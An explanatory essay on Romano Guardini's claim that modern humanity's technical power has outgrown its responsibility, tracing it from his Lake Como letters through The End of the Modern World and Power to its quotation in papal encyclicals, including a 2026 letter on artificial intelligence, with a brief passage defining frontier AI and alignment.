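# Power without responsibility in the Catholic critique of modern technology

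## What does it mean to say that power has outgrown responsibility?

Romano Guardini (1885–1968), a Catholic priest and philosopher working in Germany, wrote in *Das Ende der Neuzeit* (1950, translated as *The End of the Modern World*) that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". He was writing five years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Pope Francis quoted the line in *Laudato si'* (2015), his letter on the environment, with a longer list of powers in mind, including biotechnology, information technology and knowledge of human DNA. Pope Leo XIV quoted it again in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his letter on artificial intelligence of May 2026.

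The claim that power has outgrown responsibility means that humanity's technical power has grown faster than the responsibility, values and conscience needed to govern it. Because the claim compares two rates of growth, someone can accept it without thinking that people have become worse. People may be as conscientious as their great-grandparents, or somewhat more so, and the gap will still widen if the number of things they can do has multiplied. Nor is the claim a complaint against technology as such, since Francis sets it beside a passage expressing gratitude for medicine, engineering and communications.

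The word "trained" also implies that using power well is an ability people must learn, and may fail to learn, even when they have the power. *The question of technology as power in Romano Guardini*, an essay on his thinking about education, quotes a passage in which Guardini described technology as still adolescent from an ethical and human point of view. He asked whether people would mature to match their ever-growing work or collapse under it, and he left the question open.

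### The parts of the claim

Guardini used the word "power" narrowly. Seewald (2021), in *Menschlichkeit und Machtgefahr*, quotes his definition, which requires real energies that can change things, together with a mind that is aware of those energies and a will that directs them towards a goal. An air force that flattens a town has both force and power in this sense, while a storm that does the same has only force. When Guardini wrote of growing power, he meant that people can deliberately bring about more than they used to.

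Not every useful invention raises this question. Spectacles, an example from the essay on Guardini and education, are a fine piece of technical progress, and it would be unreasonable to say they ever made anyone worry about the future of the human being. Francis instead cites the atomic bombs, the technology that totalitarian regimes used to kill millions, and the weapons of modern war. He also corrects the claim that "humanity" has this power, since the new abilities have given dominance to those with the knowledge and, above all, the money to use them.

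Francis says that "human responsibility, values and conscience" lag behind technological power. These are three different things, and a society could be short of one without being short of the others.

Being responsible means being answerable for what a power does and accepting that one is. The claim that power has outgrown responsibility is mainly about the second condition, acceptance. Guardini held that the first is always met. Whenever people use power, or merely allow its use, some person or group is answerable, even if they don't want to be and even if affairs are so disordered that no one can find them. He thought there was a lack of people ready and able to accept the responsibility they already had, and "power without responsibility" should be understood in that sense.

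Values are the standards by which people decide what a power is worth using for. The complaint here is that the available standards have become thin. In lines that Francis borrows, Guardini says that the only norms people apply to power come from supposed necessity, which they find in either utility or security. Considering utility can help an engineer choose the cheaper of two methods for reaching a goal, but it is little help in deciding whether the goal is good. Guardini also suspected some self-deception. In an extract that the journal Oasis publishes in English, he observes that people today use power ever more completely in science and technology, while preferring not to acknowledge it and hiding it behind talk of usefulness.

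In Catholic thought, conscience is a person's judgment of reason about whether a particular act is right or wrong, and not just a feeling of guilt or unease. The act may be one the person is about to do, is doing or has done. The Church also teaches that conscience can be mistaken and needs to be formed by instruction and practice, which is why it can be described as developed or undeveloped.

The three need different remedies. An engineer with a well-formed conscience may work for a firm in which nobody will answer for the product. A minister may answer to parliament every week but have no standard to apply except economic growth. More accountability would help in the engineer's case but do little in the minister's.

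### Why the gap is dangerous when nobody means harm

Guardini was at least as worried about cases in which no one has bad intentions as he was about the obvious danger of a tyrant with powerful weapons.

Guardini called the danger *Machtgefahr*, the peril of power. According to Seewald, he used the word for a situation in which power is exercised but it becomes harder to attribute responsibility for it to anyone. The act then comes from an anonymous organisation, with no will behind it that one could appeal to and no person who could reply. Neighbouring offices direct and supervise each member, and so seem to relieve each member of responsibility. The qualification "seem" is Guardini's own, and it follows from his view that people always remain answerable.

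Suppose a chemical plant poisons a river. The purchasing department bought the cheapest permitted solvent, the engineers kept to the specification, the managers met their targets and the inspector checked what the form required. They can all truthfully say they did their jobs. No one chose to poison the river, so no one was in a position to choose otherwise. Guardini wrote that when neither an "I" nor a "we" answers the question "who did this?", the exercise of power comes to look like a natural event. People then treat it like the weather, as something to prepare for and clean up after, and few of them realize that somebody could have stopped it.

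Having so few norms makes this worse. If necessity and security are the only standards in use, people can nearly always justify the next increase in power, because a rival may get there first or a need may go unmet. Francis describes a common belief that every increase in power is itself progress, as if goodness and truth flowed automatically from technological and economic power. People who believe this have no reason to look for danger in the increase itself.

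The size of the power also matters. Carelessness with a plough ruins a field. *Philosophical and Theological Contributions by Romano Guardini and Jacques Ellul* (Singbo, 2020) quotes at length a passage in which Guardini says that man's relations with nature have reached a point of final crisis: either man succeeds in turning his mastery to good, which would be an immense accomplishment, or he is himself at an end. A mistake on that scale may leave no chance to learn from it. Guardini therefore thought that the task of the coming age would be to tame power rather than keep increasing it. *Ambivalenzen der Macht*, an article from LMU Munich, applies his words to climate change.

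Guardini holds that rules and procedures alone cannot close the gap between power and responsibility, because organisation does not by itself create morality. Francis similarly grants that we have "certain superficial mechanisms" but denies that we have an ethics, a culture and a spirituality able to set limits and teach self-restraint. In *Romano Guardini*, Codina sums up the problem in Guardini's terms, saying that man seems to have power over all things but does not yet have power over his power. Guardini used "power over power" to mean the ability to govern one's own power, including by not using it.

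### Guardini's life

Guardini came to these ideas rather indirectly. He was born in Verona on 17 February 1885 and was one year old when his parents moved to Mainz, according to The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age*. He lived in Germany for the rest of his life. He studied chemistry at Tübingen, then economics in Munich and Berlin, before taking up theology. *Romano Guardini*, a short biography from the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, which administers his literary estate, gives 1910 as the year he became a priest. He then did parish work for several years and qualified as a university teacher in Bonn in 1922. A year later, the University of Berlin appointed him to a new chair in the philosophy of religion and Catholic worldview.

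The Nanovic Institute's *Reading Romano Guardini's Inaugural Lecture One Hundred Years Later* recounts that "worldview" (*Weltanschauung*) was a fashionable term at the time, and that Guardini set out to define it precisely in close exchange with his friend, the philosopher Max Scheler. Much of his influence came from outside the lecture hall, through his leading roles in Quickborn, a Catholic youth movement that met at Rothenfels castle, and in the movement to renew Catholic worship. Between 1923 and 1925, he also published his first essays on technology, a series of letters from Lake Como.

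In 1939 the Nazi government abolished the Berlin chair and closed Rothenfels. The official reason was that the state had its own worldview and could permit no other. Seewald repeats a story from Hanna-Barbara Gerl-Falkovitz's biography that Guardini, on hearing the news, stood in front of the Humboldt monument at the university and asked how such a thing was humanly possible. Seewald connects this question with Guardini's later theory of power. In his reading, Guardini could see nothing human in the way the Nazi state used its power, because those who acted for it tried to hide their responsibility behind a bureaucratic machine.

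Guardini withdrew to the Allgäu, in southern Germany, and worked as a private scholar. According to Codina, he also gave secret lectures during this forced retirement. In the autumn of 1945 he received a chair at Tübingen, and from 1948 to 1962 he taught in Munich, where he also preached at the university church. He published his main works on power after the war, *The End of the Modern World* in 1950 and its companion volume, *Die Macht* ("Power"), in 1951. He received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in 1952, joined the commission preparing the liturgical work of the Second Vatican Council in 1961, and died in Munich on 1 October 1968.

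Guardini's readers and pupils carried his ideas well beyond Germany. Church Life Journal's *Romano Guardini* lists the German philosopher Josef Pieper, the Italian priest Luigi Giussani and Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, among his intellectual disciples. *Laudato Si and Pope Francis' "Hero", Romano Guardini* (de Gaál, 2019) reports that Ratzinger knew Guardini personally in Munich, first as a seminarian and eventually as a professor. Long before he became pope, Francis planned to write a doctoral dissertation on Guardini at the Jesuit college of Sankt Georgen, near Frankfurt, but he never wrote it.

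### Encyclicals and Catholic social teaching

The two papal letters that quote Guardini are encyclicals, formal teaching letters from a pope that take their titles from their opening words. Popes once sent them only to bishops, but modern popes often write for a much wider public. In Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical*, the philosopher Sally Scholz describes the social encyclicals as guidance on how to take part in families, institutions and states, both as a Catholic and as a "person of good will".

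Encyclicals are among the most authoritative papal documents, but a pope does not ordinarily claim to be infallible, or guaranteed against error, when he writes one. The Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) asked Catholics to give a pope's ordinary teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will, meaning a serious readiness to accept it that falls short of the assent they owe to a defined dogma. Within a single encyclical, a moral principle binds Catholics more closely than a judgment about how the economy works or what a machine will do. The diagnosis includes many judgments of this second kind because it is largely an interpretation of history, so Catholics can weigh it against the evidence without calling their faith into question. A philosopher's books also do not become doctrine because a pope quotes them.

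Both letters belong to Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and council teaching on society, the economy and politics. It began in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, in which Pope Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers and defended, among other things, a just wage and the right to form associations. The present pope, Leo XIV, chose his name with that letter in mind. The Pillar's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) reports his explanation that Leo XIII had faced the first great industrial revolution and that the Church now faces another, together with developments in artificial intelligence that challenge human dignity, justice and labour. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and released it ten days later. The letter's quotation of Guardini brought a claim from the first years of the atomic age into the argument over AI, and is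 the main reason people began discussing the diagnosis again in 2026.

### Frontier AI and alignment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and work on a mathematical proof, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Which models count as frontier AI changes from one year to the next.

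Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the values and intentions that people mean them to have. It overlaps with Guardini's concern, since both deal with power that escapes direction. But Guardini was asking about the people who direct the power, and alignment in this sense covers only the system's behaviour. Even if a model were fully aligned and did exactly what its owners intended, the owners might still have poor values, or belong to an organisation in which nobody would answer for the result.

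## What did Guardini conclude from the changes at Lake Como?

Guardini was writing about technology more than twenty years before Hiroshima, and his concern began with factories and motorboats. In 1923 he travelled to Lake Como in northern Italy, as Loré recounts in *Prospettive formative fra tradizione ed innovazione tecnologica* (2018). He described what he saw there in nine letters to a friend, whom *The Ideological Sources of Ludwig Mies van der Rohe's Architecture* (Wąs, 2022) identifies as Josef Weiger, a fellow priest. The letters came out one by one in *Die Schildgenossen*, the journal of the Quickborn youth movement, and in 1927 as a book, *Letters from Lake Como*. By the last letter, Guardini had concluded that the lake's old culture was dying and that this was a real loss, but that it would be a mistake to try to save it. He thought people would have to become capable of mastering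 the technology that was replacing it.

In the first letter, Guardini returns to a country he had not seen for twenty years. Hoyt's *The Surrender of Culture to Technology* quotes his description of a landscape whose heights and proportions met in "one clear melody", where the roofs of a small town led up to a belfry and mountains enclosed it all. People had lived on this land for centuries and reshaped every part of it. Then Guardini saw a factory standing like a box among the houses. He was mourning the breakup of this inhabited nature, not the loss of a wilderness.

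### The sailing boat and the hearth

Guardini reports in *Letters from Lake Como (II)* (1924) that the people who lived by the lake were delighted with the factories, which brought them work and food and allowed many to stay who would have had to emigrate. He explained to one man how the change looked to a visitor from the industrial north. The man understood him but saw the destruction as necessary. Eventually the man lost his temper and asked whether the country should remain poor and its people leave so that Guardini could satisfy his romantic needs. Guardini writes that he must admit the man is right, but that what is coming is still horrible, and he spends the rest of the letter trying to explain why.

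Guardini does not think human beings ever belonged in untouched nature. He agrees with the jurist Carl Schmitt that the longing for it comes from living too artificially. To make anything, people have to step back from nature and loosen its hold on them, and Guardini calls even this a sort of asceticism. Culture is therefore artificial from the beginning, and he asks how artificial it can become before people lose touch with nature altogether.

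The cargo boats on the lake were heavy, but wood, canvas and wind worked together so well that the load seemed light. Someone told Guardini that the boats had looked the same in Roman times, which he found easy to believe. Their sailors had already given up some of the closeness to nature of the South Sea islanders he had read about, who throw themselves into the surf on a bare board for fun. But a sailor is still close to the wind and water, because he has to contend with them using his eyes, his hands and his whole body. Then Guardini saw that one of these boats had been fitted with a motor and was clattering across the waves with its mast bare. An ocean liner takes the change further, because it is so large that the weather hardly affects it. The passengers eat, sleep and dance as they would in a city, and in Guardini's view the crew are essentially the same as machine operators in a factory.

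The open hearth in old Italian houses tames fire, again at the cost of some distance from nature, but it has a real flame that somebody has to light and keep alive. Guardini then describes later forms of heating. A coal furnace, once lit in the autumn, burns steadily until spring. Steam heating brings the house to a set temperature from a boiler that nobody in the room can see, and with electric heating nothing burns at all. The rooms are presumably no colder, but people no longer make and tend the fire. Guardini says, admitting that he exaggerates, that to be human is to light a fire in a sheltered place.

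He applies the same reasoning to candlelight and the plough. Candlelight had brought a baroque refectory in Munich to life for him in a way electric light never could. He grants that the motor plough means more bread and a higher standard of living, but claims that a farmer on a tractor can no longer be human as he could be behind a hand plough. This is the least convincing of his examples. Guardini describes himself as a city person who had followed a ploughman across a field, and the effort he admired also wore the ploughman out. A tractor driver still has to judge the soil and the weather.

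Guardini says that nobody can fix the point at which nearness to nature disappears, and that people notice it only long after they have passed it. Jason Peters, in Front Porch Republic's *An Ancient Legacy of Form* (2013), describes a change from mastery *of* nature to mastery *over* it. A woodworker who commented on the essay suggested a more practical test, drawing the line where a tool lets the worker ignore the tree, so that he no longer has to know the grain or how the wood dried. Barreiro (2024), in *Our Very Own Lake Como Moment*, makes a similar point from his summers in Portugal, where he learned to judge from the beach how hard the wind was blowing at sea and to place the crew's weight accordingly. He writes that sailors become both masters and pupils of the sea.

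On this reading, the person who uses the tool loses mainly skill and experience, while the man at Como was talking about income. Both points could be true, which explains how Guardini could concede the argument and still grieve. But nearness to nature is a poor measure of whether people use power well. The crews of the sailing ships that carried slaves across the Atlantic had to work with the wind as closely as the boatmen on the lake.

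### Abstraction and consciousness

In the third letter, Guardini traces the machine to a way of thinking. Every living thing is particular and happens once, while a concept covers many things by leaving out what is peculiar to each. People need concepts to speak and think, and Guardini doesn't propose giving them up. According to Wąs, Guardini complains that scientific and technical thinking came to reject the singular altogether, and that the machine is the visible symbol of a world run by conceptual schemes.

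Guardini's example is a modern house of poured concrete that he came across while walking through Padua. He admired the streets around it, where each house was different but seemed to belong with its neighbours, and the upper storeys rested on pillars over a covered walkway. Veritas Journal's *Guardini on the Dividing Point Between the Ages* reprints the passage, in which he calls the concrete house "inorganic, schematic, abstract, and, for all its practicality, barbaric". The plan for such a house could be used in any street in any town.

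Hoyt rightly finds the treatment of abstraction a little thin. People had language and general concepts for thousands of years before they poured concrete, so abstraction alone cannot have produced the change. Loré supplies part of the missing explanation by pointing to Descartes and a mathematical picture of the world, which treats quantity as what matters and has its most extreme application in the machine.

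In the fourth letter, Guardini discusses consciousness, meaning the habit of observing and explaining one's own life. He thinks any culture needs some of it, but he worries that people now have too much, because they study their history, bodies and minds as objects and leave little unobserved. This excess is like attending to each movement of each foot while walking downstairs, which is likely to make a person stumble. Guardini thinks the deeper forces of life can be known only by people who respect their secrecy, as earlier generations did in contemplation.

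Guardini did not see the growth of awareness only as damage. In *Dalla flessione tecnologica della ragione alla nemesi della ragione teoretica*, Marcolungo quotes a passage on Europe from the letters. Europeans had once judged every other culture by their own without the slightest doubt, Guardini writes, but by the 1920s they were accepting criticism from Asia and America because they felt it was justified. Marcolungo takes this to imply a new responsibility, since people who can see the whole world can no longer answer only to their own part of it.

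In Wąs's summary of the fifth letter, Guardini expects the world to impose limits that the exploitation of the earth cannot pass, and he hopes that people will then explore the world in depth instead of extending their control over more of it. In the ninth letter, he writes about limits that people would have to set for themselves.

### Two kinds of mastery

Guardini distinguishes two ways of knowing a thing, each with its own kind of mastery. In a passage that Donohue quotes in *The Courage to Let Things Be* (2025), one way "sinks into a thing and its context," and the knower tries to live with the thing. In the other, the knower tears it apart, sorts the pieces into compartments and rules over them.

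Sailboats and motorboats illustrate the difference. A sailor learns how the wind behaves on this lake and uses it as it comes. His mastery of it is limited, since he cannot steer straight into the wind or sail on a calm day. An engineer who builds a motor isolates a force, calculates how it behaves, and uses it in a device that can drive the boat in any direction at any hour. Steam heating similarly gives the owner whatever temperature he chooses.

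The second kind of mastery is far more useful, and it leaves the user with more to decide. Wind and wood rule out many purposes before anyone considers whether those purposes are good. Once people can break a force down and direct it at will, the material rules out much less, and any restraint has to come from the people themselves. This is probably the closest link between the letters and Guardini's later argument about power. The contrast overstates the historical difference, because shipwrights also measured and calculated, and good engineers often know their materials as intimately as any craftsman.

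In the sixth letter, Guardini extends the point from things to people. Loré quotes a passage in which Guardini describes an immense apparatus of teaching plans and methods. The state imposes it by right, and it uses applied psychology and biology to form living people with iron rigour. Guardini calls this a technique for subjugating the living. He writes that it is primitive compared with older ways of forming a person, but acts with a brutality that earlier times would never have tolerated. A remark reprinted in Veritas Journal shows what he would have preferred. He says that true education is rooted in being, and that the educated person's actions and surroundings all conform to an inner image.

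Guardini then says that most people have completely lost the possibility of developing freely. He exaggerates, because most people in the older Europe he admired had little schooling and little choice about how they lived. But he wrote the passage about a decade before the Nazi government took over German schools and youth groups, and he had seen that methods for controlling nature could also control people.

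Guardini's seventh letter is about the masses. He argues that the old culture was the work of a few people who had time. Art and social customs matured slowly, and every gate, staircase and proverb had its own form. In a line that Marcolungo quotes, he says that the mass alone has changed all this. Large populations need goods quickly, so factories turn out identical ones, and people in a hurry are drawn to governments that promise solutions from above. Loré points out that the Fascists had taken power in Italy the year before Guardini's visit. In this letter, Guardini treats the mass mostly as a matter of numbers and speed. He developed the idea of "mass man" as a human type only later.

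Hoyt ranks these pages with the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's *The Present Age*, but also finds a "decidedly patrician bias" in them. The criticism seems fair, because the few who had the leisure to create the old culture were seldom the people who had to emigrate from it. Guardini gives little space to this difference, although the man's outburst in the second letter had struck him so strongly.

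In the eighth letter, Guardini returns to the stone walls, the vineyards and the shallow steps that let loaded donkeys climb the hill. He thought people had once drawn on natural forces with a certain moderation, and Wąs reports that he dated its disappearance to between 1830 and 1870. Much of that moderation must have been involuntary, because a village that relies on donkeys can move only what donkeys can carry. It is therefore weak evidence that earlier generations were better at restraining themselves, since their self-restraint may never have been tested.

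### Saying yes to the new age

In the ninth letter, Guardini asks whether a fully human life is possible amid these changes. At first he answers no, at least for anyone who takes their idea of the human from the old culture. He says people can make the process gentler but cannot stop it.

He then questions the idea of humanity behind that answer. In *Man and Technique* (1994), an extract from the English edition of the letter, he argues that the new forces are destructive because the people who belong to them "are not yet on the scene". People formed by the old world lack the norms, concepts and strength to master these forces, so defending that world more fiercely would not help. He compares this with a much earlier time, when human beings faced nature as a chaos that threatened them on all sides and slowly made a world out of it. In doing so they released new forces that have produced a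 second chaos, which needs the same kind of work as the first.

So Guardini accepts the modern age. He rejects both preserving a beautiful world that is bound to perish and designing an imaginary one without the real one's faults. Those who accept the age must remain aware of everything destructive and inhuman in it. "What we need is not less technology but more", he writes, specifying "stronger, more considered, more human technology". This requires a new humanity with deeper intelligence and a new freedom and inwardness. It will have to accept large numbers of people and recognise that each person among them has rights. It will also need an inner standard that does not depend on external limitations, along with a sense of responsibility and of what is permissible.

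Guardini also rejects a religious reason for refusing modern technology. He argues that Christianity made modern science and technology possible, because only people who felt distinct from the world and sure of eternal life would have dared to break so completely with nature. He supports this with parables from the Gospels, not a history of invention, so his argument is better read as an appeal to Christians not to disown the modern world than as an established causal claim.

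Hoyt thinks the book fails at this point. In his view, Guardini wrote like a resistance fighter for eight letters and then, back in Germany, surrendered to the technocratic world. He objects most to the demand that people become "lords of the unleashed forces", because in the earlier letters Guardini had criticised the desire to be lords. He also detects traces of the Nazi spirit in some lines about blood and the German youth movement. The evidence for that is slight, and Hoyt himself acknowledges Guardini's distaste for Germanic nationalism. The objection about lordship is more serious. Guardini would have to answer that the new humanity would rule differently, but his letter is vague about how anyone would become part of it.

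Von Wendt (2018), in *Yes*, defends the turn and shows that Guardini had made it before he finished publishing the letters. In 1924, Guardini gathered 400 young people for a week to discuss the crisis of culture. He told them that they did not want to turn back and had to engage in industry and technology. He feared that the youth movement would flee from its own time, and he knew the temptation from his own family, since his mother had kept her children apart from the German society around them. Von Wendt also traces the turn to Guardini's belief that no culture is complete. Each one develops some sides of human life and neglects others, so a new one may develop what the old one neglected.

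The architect Ludwig Mies van der Rohe took Guardini's yes very seriously. According to Wąs, he marked up the letters more heavily than any other book in his library. Guardini's *Abstracción* (2012), a bilingual edition of the third letter, reproduces the German text from Mies's copy. In a lecture of 1928, Mies argued that technical development was inevitable but that spiritual values should control it. A year later he built the German pavilion in Barcelona, with walls of onyx and marble that carried no weight. Although Guardini had called a concrete house barbaric, Mies, who built with modern materials, still found a programme in the letters. Wąs adds that he ignored their religious content.

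Guardini asserts that nobody can halt the process, but he gives little argument for it. He has come to agree with the man at Como, who had told him that this was simply how things were. If that is true, people can shape the new technology but can hardly decline it. This is hard to reconcile with his later idea of power over power, which includes the ability to leave a power unused.

### How close the letters come to the later argument

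Hoyt calls the letters a rough draft of *The End of the Modern World*, and *Sitting on the Lakeshore* (Beltramini, 2023) similarly holds that the later book completed and refined their vision. The letters certainly contain its main thought, which is that forces have got loose, that the people who could master them do not yet exist, and that technical solutions will not produce such people.

In the ninth letter, Guardini writes that "we love the tremendous power of the age and its readiness for responsibility", but by 1950 he believed that people lacked this readiness. In the 1920s he had not yet carefully defined power, said little about organisations in which nobody answers for what happens, and did not consider that humanity might destroy itself. He described damage to a culture and to the inner lives of those who lose it. Marcolungo attributes the sharper tone of the later books to National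 Socialism and the Second World War. He quotes Guardini's own account, in which people began to doubt during the First World War that more power meant progress, and the Second made the matter plain.

Guardini still had the older worry in the late 1950s, when he gave a lecture called "The Machine and Humanity" at the Munich College of Technology (in 1959, by Hoyt's dating). The English edition prints it after the letters, and Mars Hill Audio's *What is lost with labor saving devices* gives a long extract. Guardini says that each new machine takes over something people used to master with their own abilities, which frees them but also takes away a chance to create, to experience the world and to develop. He returns to the sailing ship, this time admitting that voyages on it were often dangerous, and asks, without answering, whether a few peaceful days in a floating hotel are, on the whole,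 a gain or a loss. He says the value of the freedom that machines bring depends decisively on what people do with it. He also worries that minds occupied with useful tasks will lose the capacity for religious experience, and repeats a saying he had heard from Westphalia, that second sight disappears where the railway comes.

Hoyt finds the lecture safe and dull, and complains that nobody could tell from it that the Holocaust had happened. It is gentler than the books on power that Guardini had already published. He was still asking what machines do to the people who use them, even when they work perfectly and harm nobody.

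## Why did Guardini think modern people were not trained to use power?

Guardini had seen forces at Lake Como that nobody seemed able to master. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950), he argues that modern people never learned to use power because they did not think they had to. They trusted nature, the free individual and whatever human beings built. People with these beliefs will welcome every new power without asking who is fit to hold it. Much of the book traces how Europeans acquired these beliefs and then lost them.

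The book began as lectures that Guardini gave in Tübingen in 1947–48 and in Munich in 1949 to introduce a course on Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and religious thinker (Seitschek 2024, *Untergang und neuer Anfang*). His listeners had lived through Nazi rule and a second lost war. They knew about Hiroshima, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. Friends who heard the lectures advised him to publish them, and he subtitled the book "An Attempt at Orientation". Greisch (2021), in *Mächte und Gewalten*, counts it among his speeches to the times rather than his systematic works. That partly explains why he covers ancient Greece to the atomic age in about a hundred pages and supports some very large claims with so little evidence.

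### The medieval world and the modern one

Guardini judges every age by how far it allowed human dignity to develop in its own circumstances, a standard that Catherine Yanko discusses in Genealogies of Modernity's *Human Dignity in the Technological Age* (2020). He starts with the ancient Greeks, who he says lived inside a world they had no wish to go beyond. *L'affaire Guardini* (Alagna, 2021) shows how he connects their astronomy with their politics. The Greeks pictured a cosmos with no fixed point outside it from which anyone could see the whole, and they kept founding and wrecking states without building a larger political union that would last. Guardini thinks each age takes for granted a picture of the world that shapes everything its people do, but he does not say that the Greeks' astronomy caused their politics or the reverse.

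Medieval Christians had the fixed point that the Greeks lacked. They placed God both beyond the outermost sphere of the heavens and in the depths of the soul. In Greisch's summary, this gave them a new freedom to rise above the world to God and turn back to shape it. In a passage that Seitschek quotes, Guardini says medieval people saw symbols everywhere. For them the world consisted of forms that pointed to God, not of elements, energies and laws.

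This mattered for power because rulers had a standard above them. Guardini does not claim they lived up to it. In a chapter that appears in English as *The Persistence of Christian Signs in a Secularized Society* (1950), he recalls that emperors and popes heaped abuse on one another, but says that even injustice "stood measured and condemned by Christianity". Greisch wonders whether he passes over political power too quickly. Guardini treats the struggle between emperor and pope as a dispute about the unity of the order they both lived in, although medieval thinkers such as Duns Scotus and William of Ockham worked hard on the concept of power itself. Their work might have helped his case by showing that people once thought power needed careful study.

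Once astronomers and philosophers had replaced the closed cosmos with an infinite universe, the world no longer had a top or a place for God, and human beings found themselves merely "somewhere", as Guardini puts it. Nature, the subject and culture then became the final explanation of things. *Conferencias de Romano Guardini*, a Spanish collection that includes part of his *World and Person* (1939), describes nature as everything that exists before people do anything to it. Nature is also a standard, since showing that something is natural settles the question. The subject is the self-governing individual. People in the Renaissance admired exceptional men who lived by their own law. Later generations applied the same standard to everyone, and an act came to count as valid if it truly came from the person who did it.

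In Guardini's account of modern thought, culture is what individuals make of nature. Grimi (2019), in *Uomo, natura, cultura*, quotes his description of how people stopped seeing the world as God's creation and their own work as service to God, and began to think of themselves as creators. Scientists, politicians, economists, artists and teachers freed their fields from faith and from any ethics binding on all of them, and gave each field its own rules. Guardini holds that the ideas of nature, the individual and culture support one another, and that modern people thought nobody could explain these ideas by anything more basic, or needed to.

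These beliefs leave little room for an ethics of power. If economists follow only the rules of economics and generals only those of strategy, nobody is responsible for asking whether a new power is good for people as a whole. People who believe that nature is wise and that individuals are their own law also have little reason to ask.

### The loss of trust

Guardini, whom Grimi quotes, says that perhaps since the 1930s people had stopped speaking of "Mother Nature" and had begun to feel that nature was strange and dangerous. Scientists now described it as a complicated set of relations and functions that people could think about only in the abstract, which he called "non-natural nature". In a passage that a history teacher quotes in the Catholic Education Resource Center's *Romano Guardini & "The End of the Modern World"*, he says that technologists saw nature as "a cold body of facts" and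 as raw material.

Trust in culture did not survive the wars and Nazism. In the same essay, Guardini asks whether such things could have happened if Europe's culture had really been at its peak. He thinks people's honour, conscience and sense of responsibility must have been weakening for a long time before anyone could plan destruction so deliberately, and he rejects the comforting answer that a few degenerate men were to blame.

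Seitschek, by contrast, says that Guardini saw Nazism more as a break with the past than as a result of it. But in a 1965 lecture to German Red Cross nursing sisters, also in the Spanish collection, Guardini denies that it was a break and says that positivism, liberalism and every attempt to build a culture without Christ helped prepare the way for it. This is unfair to liberals, many of whom the Nazis jailed or drove abroad. Still, it shows that he blamed the failure on modern Europe and not only on Germany, and he needs that wider claim for his diagnosis to apply to everyone.

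### Mass man, and work that nobody feels

Guardini thought the free individual was giving way to mass man, the human type that goes with technology and planning. Mass man accepts everyday goods and habits as planners and machines supply them, and believes this is reasonable and right. He has no particular wish to live on his own initiative. As Alagna explains, mass man fits himself into an organisation without being forced, and even his leader is the same kind of person rather than a great personality.

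The danger is that those in charge come to treat such people as things. Tomasi quotes Guardini as saying that this was happening in normal government and administration as well as in the extremes of war. Officials find a man through statistics, assign him a place and use him for a purpose. Guardini says that they are dealing with a phantom, and that even when they do violence to him, it isn't really aimed at him. In Alagna's reading, people look for a human being and find a category, such as a proletarian, a German or a Jew, so they can destroy someone while remaining indifferent to who he is.

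Guardini nevertheless insists that "mass" is not an insult. Grimi points out that Guardini refuses to compare the modern masses with the plebs of ancient Rome and calls the mass a basic structure of human history. Guardini also distinguishes between personality and person. Personality, meaning a rich and original character, was always an ideal for the few. A person is someone whom God has called and who must answer for his own acts, so an unremarkable clerk is as fully a person as Goethe was. Mass man can remain a person even if he has to give up personality.

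Mass man may even gain something from his condition, because people who share the same work and dangers can be loyal to one another. Guardini hoped that goodness and justice might grow again from this comradeship. Such people may also have the discipline to put a task before self-expression. The Distributist Review contrasts mass man with the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche's "last man", who wants only comfort and safety. Guardini thought that life in the mass could instead produce an inner freedom and strength of character that earlier people had not needed. This partly answers the complaint that the Como letters were patrician. But comradeship and discipline can serve any purpose, and the Nazis praised both constantly. Guardini's hope therefore depends on whether members of the mass remain persons who will refuse an order.

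In the Como letters, Guardini had regretted that machines come between people and the wind, water and fire they use. By 1950 he thought people knew and did far more than they could feel, and his worry had shifted to responsibility. He asks what will happen to it when an act loses its concrete shape and disappears into formulas and apparatus. The crew of a bomber flying at night, for example, might follow a course, watch an instrument and release bombs over people they never saw. They knew what they were doing, but nothing in the experience resembled killing a family.

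Guardini called the person who lives like this "non-human man". By "human" he meant the kind of life, with knowledge and action close to experience, that had been normal from antiquity until well into the modern age. He intended no moral judgment. He disliked the term and feared that readers would take it to mean "inhuman", and a note in the English translation says that readers of the first editions did.

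### The argument about power

In a passage Seewald quotes from *Power*, the 1951 sequel, Guardini says that the modern age felt every increase in scientific and technical power simply as a gain. He takes the doubts that the two world wars raised as a sign that a new epoch is beginning.

Guardini argues that modern people were mistaken about power because it can serve evil as well as good, depending on the will that directs it. More power therefore only lets people do more good or more harm. The Catholic Education Resource Center's essay quotes him as saying that "the facts prove that man often takes an evil road".

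Guardini then says that people's power over things and over one another has increased monstrously, while the responsibility, clear awareness and strong character needed to use it well "have not kept pace with its growth at all". The next sentence is the one both popes quote, that contemporary man has not been trained to use power well. The German verb is *erziehen*, which covers bringing up a child as well as schooling, so Guardini means more than a course in professional ethics. He adds that people are barely aware of the problem, apart from the external dangers that the war had made obvious.

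Guardini thought that no one had worked out an ethics of power that guided people in practice, or educated either leaders or the public in one. He concluded that if no one consciously answers for power, instinct, selfishness or supposed necessity will direct it. He called such power "demonic" because he believed that demons, in the biblical sense, were behind these forces.

The argument is coherent, but Guardini mostly asserts its comparison between the character of earlier and modern Europeans. He writes that "close examination" proves his point, but he doesn't carry out that examination. Strength of character in 1650 and in 1950 would be hard to measure. His best evidence is the war, which shows that people used enormous power terribly, but not that their grandparents would have used it better.

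His claim that there was no effective ethics of power is also open to question. Seewald objects that Guardini describes how modern people unleashed power but leaves out how they restrained it. They wrote constitutions, limited the state by law and gave individuals rights, including freedom of conscience and religion, on an unprecedented scale. Only the year before the book came out, West Germany had adopted a constitution whose first article declares human dignity inviolable.

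Guardini could answer that these laws restrain governments but do little about the growth of technical power. He could also repeat his point that organisation does not by itself create morality. German doctors, for example, had a professional ethic going back to Hippocrates, and in 1931 their government issued strict guidelines on medical experiments. Within ten years, German doctors were killing disabled patients. People had developed an ethics for powerful professions, but Guardini was right to doubt how deeply it had formed those who were supposed to follow it.

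### Values borrowed from Christianity

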